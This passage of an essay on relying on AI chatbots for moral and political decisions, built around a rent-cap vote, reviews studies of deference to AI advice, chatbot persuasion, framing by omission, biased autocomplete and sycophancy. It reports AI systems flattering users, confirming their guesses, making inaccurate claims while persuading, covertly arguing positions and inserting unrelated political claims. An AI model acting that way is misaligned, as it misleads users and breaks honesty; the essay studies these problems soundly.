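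Landes, Voinea and Uszkai propose that artificial moral advisers should be "inspiration machines", which help a user see something for herself, rather than "authority machines", which tell her what to do. An inspiration machine might ask her why she would choose a vegan pizza over a steak, for instance. In their example, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has botched her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. The colleague was joking and didn't know about the mistake, but that doesn't matter because she checked the statistics herself. In the same way, an AI could help someone think about morality without being sincere or reliable.

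Some writers favour an adviser that questions its users as Socrates did. They also think the right tone is hard to find, because users will obey a machine they regard as an authority and ignore one they think is guessing. The wording of the output can't guarantee how users will respond. A question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an instruction, and a blunt assertion can set someone thinking.

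### Persuaded by reasons or by the recommendation

If a chatbot gives reasons for its verdict, users might consider the reasons or just accept the verdict. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas to try to find out which happens. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300.

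In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas with four sentences of advice and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but only half of the participants were told it came from ChatGPT. The others were told it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but advice attributed to the AI was about equally persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes a similar finding for policy messages, which moved readers' views by nearly 10 points on average, with no significant difference between labels.

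In the second study, 490 people first answered a dilemma and then asked the adviser, AdviceAI, for help with other problems. It gave half of them sensible replies and the rest nonsense, such as advising someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version's quality at 38 and the nonsensical version's at −33. Everyone then saw AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and answered again. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been sensible, and about 29 points apart when it had been absurd. The difference wasn't significant, and it gives no sign that people relied less on the bad adviser.

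These results could mean that people were judging the reasons on their merits. To test this, the third study gave each of 663 people a selfish recommendation followed by either plausible reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma, or ridiculous reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, while the one with ridiculous reasons made them about 7 points more altruistic. Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer when advice "seems good enough" and stop when they see an obvious fault.

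The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The reported averages imply that plausible reasons moved people by roughly 10 points, so reasons may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. Reasons also had little to add in these dilemmas, because everyone can see the appeal of an extra $100. They might matter more for rent caps, where most voters don't know the main considerations.

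People may also be more sensitive to the source of an argument when the question is political. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing for the consensus among academic economists when participants perceived it as politically biased. The study's topic is closer to the building question than a dispute about a laptop is.

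If Landes, Francis and Everett are right, adding reasons to a verdict isn't enough to make an inspiration machine. Participants in their third study said plausible reasons made them rethink more than a bare recommendation did, but their answers moved by about the same amount in both cases. So the voter may believe an argument convinced her when she would have accepted the verdict without it.

### How far chatbots move political opinions

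Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, but they measure the effect of chatbots instructed to persuade people, whereas the voter's chatbot is only answering her question.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The typical persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

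Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. In general, models were more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Someone talking to the fact-heavy version therefore heard about nine or ten inaccurate claims in one conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9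 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of good ones and turns to false ones. Today's leading models are more accurate, but they may still face the same pressure.

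These results also undermine the indirect way of judging arguments that Goldman recommended. A novice may be impressed that a chatbot always has another fact to offer, but offering more facts was associated with lower accuracy.

Preferences between candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt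 and colleagues, 2026) extended this research from opinions to behaviour.

All these participants had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group unknowingly used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

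The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason the hidden persuasion had less effect is that 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. The chatbot's remarks were also brief. They still made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

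The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much in a month as GPT-4o's did in the earlier experiments, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

This is reassuring about secret campaigns but less so about the voter, because she raised the subject herself. Few people do this, according to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. How the chatbot responds to those few users depends largely on its developer's rules.

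### A verdict or a survey of views

Developers generally tell their models not to volunteer verdicts on contested questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the best case for views it doesn't hold. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

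The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has since revised, set a similar default. They told models to describe the significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support and the quality of its evidence. They made an exception for matters such as grave violations of human rights, which models should call wrong.

Such rules help only to the extent that the company is committed to them. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was easy to notice, but any one user would find it much harder to detect a slight bias in a chatbot's account of rent caps. Outsiders could detect it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time.

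A clear advantage of a survey of views over a verdict is that it replaces a contested question with several that people can check. There is no agreed test for whether rent caps are unfair, but a voter can read what tenants' groups have published to check the claim that they support this cap because it prevents sudden evictions. She still depends on the AI for these answers, but this is an ordinary kind of dependence that a track record can support.

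The usual objection to presenting both sides of disputed questions is that somebody has to decide which questions are disputed. A chatbot that gives both sides on whether vaccines cause autism misleads people about the evidence. So does one that treats a live dispute among economists as settled, and in both cases the user doesn't see the judgement that went wrong. Somebody also has to decide whose disagreement counts. If most economists thought that strict rent caps reduce building while the public was evenly divided, giving each side equal space would misrepresent expert opinion, but giving space in proportion to expert opinion would look partisan to half the public. Counting economists also makes little sense when the question is whether the caps are fair, because economists have no special authority on fairness.

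An AI that surveys the considerations on a contested question has to judge which ones matter, but it leaves the reader to decide how much weight each deserves. An AI that gives a verdict makes both judgments. The choice of considerations can still influence the reader a great deal, which is a problem of framing.

Surveys have drawbacks too. Someone who has to vote tomorrow and gets six balanced paragraphs may be no closer to a decision, and may go with her first impression. Withholding a verdict can also hide useful information. If the evidence on building favours one side by three to one, she is better off hearing that than hearing that experts disagree.

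The chatbot should therefore answer the two questions differently. On how a cap would affect building, it should give its best estimate, its confidence and the views of dissenting economists, because there is evidence on the question and she can compare the estimate with other sources. On fairness, it could tell her which verdict follows from which priorities: a cap looks better if she cares most about keeping current tenants in their homes, and worse if she cares most about people still looking for one. She would then have to decide which group matters more to her vote. It isn't certain that models can reason well from different priorities. Only 13 of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether a model could adapt its moral judgements to a different set of values.

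## Letting an AI frame the question

The voter asks her chatbot what she should consider before voting on the rent cap. It gives her five points, two for the cap and three against, and all five are true. She accepts them all, and by the end of the evening she has decided to vote against the cap.

A reply like this settles four things for her. The first is which question to ask. The reply might address whether the city should cap rents, for example, when she might have asked how it could keep her neighbours from having to move away. The second is which options are open. The ballot offers only yes or no, but a voter who knows that the council could also pay housing allowances may vote against the cap in the hope of something better. The third is which considerations count. The fourth is the wording, since "tenant protection" and "price control" can describe the same clause.

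### How a list of truths can mislead

Suppose that the voter, given a free month to think, would recognise six considerations, all of them true, and would weigh them like this:

| For the measure | Weight | Against the measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tenants can stay in their homes | 3 | Builders put up fewer flats | 4 |
| Tenants can predict their rent | 2 | Landlords spend less on repairs | 1 |
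| Fewer children have to change schools | 2 | The city has to pay for inspectors | 1 |

The measure wins by 7 to 6. If the chatbot leaves out the children, the measure loses by 5 to 6, even though nothing the voter has read is false. The measure would also lose if the chatbot left out either of the other points in its favour, but its lead would grow if the chatbot left out a point against it.

Wording can have the same effect. If the list mentions both "fewer new flats" and "longer waits for newcomers", and she gives the second a further 2, she has counted much the same harm twice and the measure loses 7 to 8. It also loses 7 to 8 if a vivid description of damp and mould raises her weight for repairs from 1 to 3. Few people vote by adding up numbers, and some considerations matter only in combination, but changes like these can easily reverse a close decision however she makes it.

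The usual tests for testimony miss the problem because they assess statements one at a time. All five points on the list are true, so a fact-checker would pass it and a benchmark would score it at 100%. Iizuka's filter, which lets a user reject the answers she judges false, would have no false answers to remove.

Work on search engines suggests how these tests might apply to the list after all. In *Search engines and the public use of reason*, Elgesem proposes that a search engine gives the user testimony about which information is most relevant to her query. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's list implies that its points are the main ones, and leaving out the children may make that implication false. This seems right for a list that someone requested. But it doesn't make the error much easier to find, because the voter would have to think of the missing point herself, and she asked for the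 list because she wasn't sure what the points were. It also helps little with the choice of question, since there may be no fact about which question is correct.

Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, looks directly at the choice of question. On her account, a search engine has to work out what the user is asking and then point them towards an answer. Somebody who types "eggs" might want a recipe or a biology lesson, so the results can answer the wrong question even if every page is accurate. Munton's main example comes from Safiya Noble, who in 2011 searched for "black girls" while looking for things to do with her teenage nieces and got pages of sexualised content.

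Munton argues that such systems should return some information in response to a query even if it doesn't serve what the user wants at that moment, because search engines change how accessible information is to everybody, and so influence what people can readily imagine and which categories they think in. Philosophers use "salience" to mean how readily something comes to mind or holds attention. If the chatbot's answers about housing always begin with construction, the voter may come to think of construction first whenever housing comes up, even in conversations without AI, and even if she has acquired no false beliefs.

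### What to ask, and when to stop

Every inquiry leaves things out, so an omission is not a fault in itself. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, illustrates this with someone who needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has and spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting them. In that time she could learn a lot about the people and traffic around her, but she must ignore nearly all of it to get the count right.

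Friedman calls the norms that govern inquiry zetetic, from a Greek verb for seeking. Her central norm is that anyone who wants to work out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to do so. This is in tension with the ordinary norms for belief, which always permit a person to believe what excellent evidence supports and never require her to ignore the traffic. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, replies that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic, which would remove much of the conflict. On either view, the norms for belief cover how the voter should assess the five points she has, but only norms of inquiry cover whether she should look for a sixth.

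Evidentialists have traditionally said that rationality does not require her to look. Feldman ties a belief's justification to the evidence the believer has, and treats whether to gather more as a moral or prudential question. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, disagree. They think that when we criticise people for being gullible, closed-minded or living in a bubble, we are criticising them as believers. They also argue that there is no sharp line between evidence a person has and evidence she could easily get. We often know that we could check a second news source, even though we don't know what it will report. They suggest that taking a stance on a question may bring a duty to do some of this checking. More pressing duties can override this one, and there are many ways to fulfil it.

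If Flores and Woodard are right, a voter who never looks past the chatbot's list has failed epistemically. If Feldman is right, she may have been careless as a citizen while still believing just what her evidence supported. Even under Feldman's evidentialism, though, she should already be less confident in a verdict that rests on a margin of one, because her evidence includes the fact that a short list is a selection.

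The margin also gives her a reasonable rule for when to stop looking. Before accepting a frame, she should ask whether any point she could still expect to find would change her mind. At 12 to 3, probably none would, so she can stop. At 6 to 5, a single omission could reverse her vote, so she should at least read one leaflet from the tenants' association and one from the landlords'. Both groups will frame the issue too, but each has a motive to mention what the other leaves out. She doesn't need to spend a month of evenings on the question. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a book by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes his view that people with limited time and attention can rationally avoid further evidence because it would clutter their thinking.

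### Supplying questions instead of conclusions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes that AI systems should help people frame questions the way a philosophy tutor would. He worries that people face too many decisions to manage alone, but that if AI systems frame those decisions for them, the priorities that guide their lives will not come from them.

A good tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject and helps him work out a considered view, without trying to convert him to her own. For example, a student who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief should meet the case of the stopped watch. Someone looks at her stopped watch, which reads noon, when it happens to be noon. Her belief that it is noon is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people conclude that she doesn't know the time. If the student changes his mind,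 he does so on his own judgment, no matter who raised the question.

Koralus says that a judgement that would survive such questioning is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. The judgement only has to survive an appropriate range of questions, since nobody can consider every possible one. A scientist, for example, can trust a thermometer without first refuting the hypothesis of an evil demon. Koralus calls this range an inquiry complex. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* defines it as a structured set of questions that the relevant community of truth-seekers tends to agree a person must face to have a serious view. Members of the community needn't agree on the answers, just as philosophers who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that a dissertation has skipped the obvious objection.

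This supplies a standard for omissions that doesn't depend on which side is right, which the voter's list lacked. A set of questions about rent caps is good if tenants' groups, landlords and housing economists would all accept that it covers what matters. It would probably include "What happens to children who have to move?", and a chatbot that left that question out would have made a mistake that others could point to.

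Koralus says that questions can mislead as well. In his example, a hungry person in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long reflection. The delivery app asks whether she has seen what is most popular today. She feels she is missing out and orders that instead, for a reason she would reject if she thought about it. He therefore requires the system to aim at the truth, not merely to phrase its sentences as questions.

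That requirement is hard to verify. Koralus acknowledges that the tutor's own view guides which questions she asks, and a tutor who sincerely seeks the truth can still have blind spots. Asking three questions about construction and none about schools would sway the voter much as the five points did. The voter would at least have to answer the questions herself, which gives her more chances to notice that something is missing.

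HAI Lab, the Oxford group behind the proposal, has released a prototype called Inquiry Chat. It stores questions as a graph, with background material for each, and an AI takes the user through them by text or voice. The first two sets come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A user could work carefully through either set without meeting a question Mill didn't raise, so a lot still depends on who picks the source text. For the rent cap, there may be no single community to consult. Koralus would let users choose which communities' questions their systems draw on, but a voter who chose only the tenants' association would get the tenants' framing.

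### What a person would have met on the way

Even a complete set of questions would not replace working out the argument oneself, according to the philosopher P.D. Magnus. In *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he describes starting papers with a conclusion in mind and finding, as he spelled out the argument, that it led elsewhere and he no longer believed the conclusion. A person who types in a thesis and has a language model fill in the details gets a defence of the thesis and never reaches the point where she would have changed her mind. She will see little sign of this in the finished text, because a competent writer can defend almost any philosophical position with superficially persuasive arguments.

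Magnus extends the argument to reading. He has read Descartes' *Meditations* perhaps a dozen times and still notices new things when he teaches it, so he couldn't write down in advance what a student should get from it. Any summary replaces the open-ended discoveries a reader might make with the ones the summariser made. He accepts that summaries by people have the same defect. If the voter reads the measure itself, she might find a clause about buildings of a certain age that neither campaign has mentioned and that she wouldn't have found from a list of the main points.

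The argument rests on Magnus's experience as a writer and teacher, and other people report the opposite. In Marginal Revolution's *A scientific benefit (and cost) of AI innovation* (2026), one writer reports being able to sketch an argument, find the first serious objections and reach a provisional verdict in an afternoon instead of a fortnight. As a result, the writer explored far more ideas and dropped the bad ones sooner because so little work had gone into them. Magnus could reply that some ideas look bad in the first afternoon but good after a fortnight. Still, trying twenty ideas exposes a person to alternatives they would miss if they had time for only two.

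The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* observes that scientists also discover what they think by explaining a project to a colleague, and that talking to a suitable AI might preserve this benefit. It might well if the scientist does the explaining, but a scientist who just asks for a finished draft skips that step.

### Suggestions nobody asked for

The voter asked for her list and could see that it was a list. Many writing tools offer words without being asked, completing a sentence whenever the writer pauses. Researchers have used these *writing assistants* to observe how people adopt a frame.

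Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

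Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the task, which was ample time, leaned towards the assistant's side. Participants' opinions leaned the same way in a later survey, where 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The two assistants had small effects on attitudes, of 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, but these came from a few minutes of writing.

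Few participants noticed the slant. A frame is evidently harder to notice when it fits a person's existing opinion, since 10% of participants who already shared the assistant's opinion found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people didn't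 accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference.

A likely reason is that such a warning gives the writer nothing to act on. Knowing that suggestions may be biased, she inspects each one, finds it reasonable and carries on, but she can't inspect the suggestions that never appeared.

Interviews support this explanation. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a similar assistant, then went through a replay of the session with them. Writers described pausing to think of what to say next and reading the assistant's suggestion instead. They then considered whether they agreed with it rather than what they thought about social media. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, explaining that however negative the suggestions were, "they weren't wrong".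 Another deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society, which weakened the claim but didn't change its subject. Some writers who rejected a suggestion then argued against it, so they still wrote about the assistant's topic.

They still felt in control because they could change or delete anything. One denied having been influenced, citing the suggestions he or she had rejected. They could decide which suggestions to keep, but the assistant still determined which ones they had to choose from.

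Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever text was already there, so someone who had begun to write about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. Compared with the unaided group, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics.

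All these assistants were instructed to take a side, unlike ordinary ones. The experiments show how a slanted tool can affect people's opinions in the short run, but not how slanted the tools on people's phones are. The hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested barely changed anyone's opinion, partly because many participants never saw the chatbot's remarks. The writers who used the slanted assistants, by contrast, saw suggestions nearly every time they paused. They then supported the suggested points with stories from their own lives, which may have made the points more convincing to them.

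### Teachers, newspapers and search engines

One objection is that none of this is unique to AI. A teacher decides what goes on the syllabus, an editor decides what goes on the front page, and a search engine ranks some pages above others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general argument in defence of "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, which steer people's choices without removing any options. He argues that every choice is framed in some way, so objecting to framing as such is pointless.

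Koralus replies that Sunstein fails to distinguish frames that somebody designed from frames that developed without a designer. Many old cities took shape without a planner, and calling their streets "urban planning" doesn't help us decide whether to trust the planning department. Koralus also notes that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest, and that some shrink with experience. These replies are fair, but a chatbot's list doesn't fit neatly into either kind of frame. Although probably nobody at the company decided to leave out the schoolchildren, the omission came from training that the company designed and could change.

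The objection is right that selection is unavoidable, and the same arithmetic would apply to a person who took her frame from one newspaper. But other people can catch a newspaper's slant more easily than a chatbot's. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so readers can complain about it together and a rival can print what it left out. A chatbot may fit its list to the individual user. Koralus raises this as a problem for personalised nudges, since people who each see something different have no shared experience to object to. His own design is also highly personalised, and he relies on users' control over their systems to make that safe. One model may also repeat the same omission in many private conversations, where nobody can see the pattern.

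In another respect the chatbot is the better source, because the voter can ask it for the landlords' list, the tenants' list or the question both sides avoid, and get each within seconds. A teacher won't usually teach the course again from the opposite side. But the voter has to think of asking, and someone who has just received a confident answer has little reason to suspect there was a better question. Dan Cohen, in the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, describes today's chatbots as answer machines that sit on the "A side of Q&A".

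So whether the AI widens or narrows her frame depends on what she had already considered. If she had thought only of her own rent, the chatbot's five points are an improvement. But more points don't guarantee a better vote. If she had started with only the two heaviest considerations in the table, she would have voted against the measure by 4 to 3. The chatbot's five points would have kept her against it, by 6 to 5, even though the full list favours the measure.

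It also matters whether the voter lists her own considerations before she asks the chatbot. The writers in the interviews saw the assistant's ideas before they had finished forming their own. If the voter also asks first, she may never find out what she would have listed herself. The chatbot can only add to her list if she writes it first and then asks what a landlord, or a family still looking for a flat, would add.

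## Asking an AI to confirm or correct a belief

The voter now leans against the rent cap, mainly because she thinks it would reduce home building. She is 60% confident of this. She tells the chatbot her view and asks whether she is right, and it says she is.

How much the chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence depends on what it would have said if she had been wrong. If it would have agreed anyway, its agreement is no evidence. Suppose she thinks it agrees with users' true views 95% of the time and with their false ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should rise from 60% to (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 93%. But if it actually agrees with false views 90% of the time, replacing 0.10 with 0.90 gives 61%, so her confidence should hardly have changed. Disagreement would have been much stronger evidence, because this chatbot rarely disagrees.

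She reasoned correctly but overestimated the chatbot's reliability. Suppose she holds 100 views with 60% confidence each, and 60 of them are true, so her confidence matches how often she is right. The chatbot agrees with 57 of the true views and 36 of the false ones. She is now 93% confident in each of those 93 views, but only 61% of them are true. If she then rephrases each question and counts a second "yes" as fresh evidence, her confidence will pass 99%, although even two independent "yes" answers from this chatbot would justify only about 63%.

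Researchers call an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy "sycophancy". It can also lead users to overrate the system. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model as more capable and reliable, and even as having more integrity. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that people who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change tended to find ChatGPT's exchanges about it more credible. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's prior beliefs were related to how reliable they thought an automated fact-checker was, especially when the researchers described it as not very accurate. It is often sensible to trust a source more because it agrees with something one has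 good reason to believe, but only if the source might have disagreed.

### When the evidence follows the guess

Sycophancy can mislead even a user who has no bias towards her own view, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a person sees some initial data, divides her confidence among several hypotheses, picks one at random in proportion to that confidence, and tells the chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and gives her data from the process she is trying to understand. Over many rounds she comes to favour the true hypothesis, if it is among those she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her the kind of data her guess predicts. She treats these data as independent evidence and updates on them by Bayes' theorem.

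On average, she learns nothing from the reply. If d₀ is the initial data, d₁ the chatbot's reply and h any one of the hypotheses, then p(h | d₀, d₁), averaged over the guesses she might make and the replies she might get, equals p(h | d₀), the probability she gave h before she asked. This is because she guesses in proportion to her beliefs, so each reply turns up exactly as often as those beliefs predict.

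Each person still becomes more certain. Suppose 100 people each give hypothesis A 60% and hypothesis B 40%. About 60 of them suggest A to the chatbot and 40 suggest B. After enough rounds, 60 people are almost certain of A and 40 are almost certain of B. The average confidence in A is still 60%, but if A is true, 40 people are almost certain of something false.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's number game. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would feel confirmed after seeing 8-10-12, but would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess was wrong.

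| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

About as few people found the rule with the uninstructed chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses. Five times as many found it when they were given random sequences. Confidence fell steeply in that group, which was reasonable because 70% still had the wrong answer.

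Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. It suggests that the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples did more harm than compliments would have, even though the examples were all valid, like the five true points about the rent cap. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, in which case the examples were not meant to please. They also acknowledge that people might behave differently with beliefs they care about.

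### How sycophantic current models are

The 90% in the voter's calculation is invented, and no single measured figure can replace it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that studies have counted very different things as sycophancy, from agreeing with false claims to taking the user's side in a quarrel.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations of several turns, including 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the models failed about half the time or more. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the eight. Models do much better with plain falsehoods. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models with false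 statements, such as that a square has five sides. Even when the user kept repeating the statement, the models affirmed it in only 0.08% to 12.3% of replies. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a model probably has more grounds to agree with a user about rent caps, where both sides have reasonable arguments, than about squares.

Results also depend on wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which just asking "are you sure?" changed models' answers on 46% of classifications. It criticises existing benchmarks for testing only one fixed script.

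Reducing sycophancy can make models less supportive. *FIGS* found that instructing models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but seven of the eight models then failed more often to offer support that the user's situation called for. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or moralising.

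The effects on users are less clear than those in the models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with more and less sycophantic versions of an AI. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise didn't differ significantly between versions. Perhaps even the least sycophantic version was sycophantic enough to raise people's confidence, or perhaps talking an opinion through makes people surer of it however the AI replies.

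*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. The ordinary model it tested used measurably sycophantic language, but the model's advice brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. A more sycophantic version brought choices together less. According to the paper, the results may differ for politics and other subjects tied to people's identities. Still, the study is good evidence that a somewhat sycophantic adviser can improve people's judgement on balance, presumably because its advice favours true answers to some extent.

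### One-sided questions

An AI can give a one-sided reply without being sycophantic. If a voter asks "Why do rent caps reduce building?", a chatbot that lists the reasons has answered her question. She will probably become more confident that rent caps reduce building, even though she asked for only one side.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied such questions in 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 people. Participants wrote search terms on subjects such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy. Most terms were neutral, but there was a weak tendency for them to lean towards what the participant already believed (correlations between 0.13 and 0.34). Leung and Urminsky also randomly assigned people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad".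 The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and gas prices still ended up substantially different, by about half a standard deviation. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current one might cover the other side more fully.

In the experiments where people were asked why they had chosen their search term, only 5% to 11% said it was to confirm their beliefs. Letting people run a second search didn't weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, although only 130 people took part in that experiment. Asking people beforehand to imagine having searched for the opposite roughly halved the effect.

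Changing the chatbot's answers worked better than asking users to correct for them. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. This half came away with more positive beliefs about ageing, and found their answers just as useful and relevant as the other half did. This suggests that chatbots could give broader answers without becoming less helpful to users, though it doesn't show that the users' beliefs became more accurate.

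A chatbot's memory may make it harder to ask a neutral question. If the voter complained about the rent cap last week, a chatbot that keeps notes on its users may already have her opinion stored when she asks "Do rent caps reduce building?" In one benchmark described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a user states their background and core beliefs before asking which of two positions the model supports, and siding with those beliefs counts as sycophancy. Memory could supply the same cues without the user typing them, though how much it does so in practice is an open question. Memory can also improve an answer, for instance if the notes include that the voter is a tenant.

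### Reports of delusions

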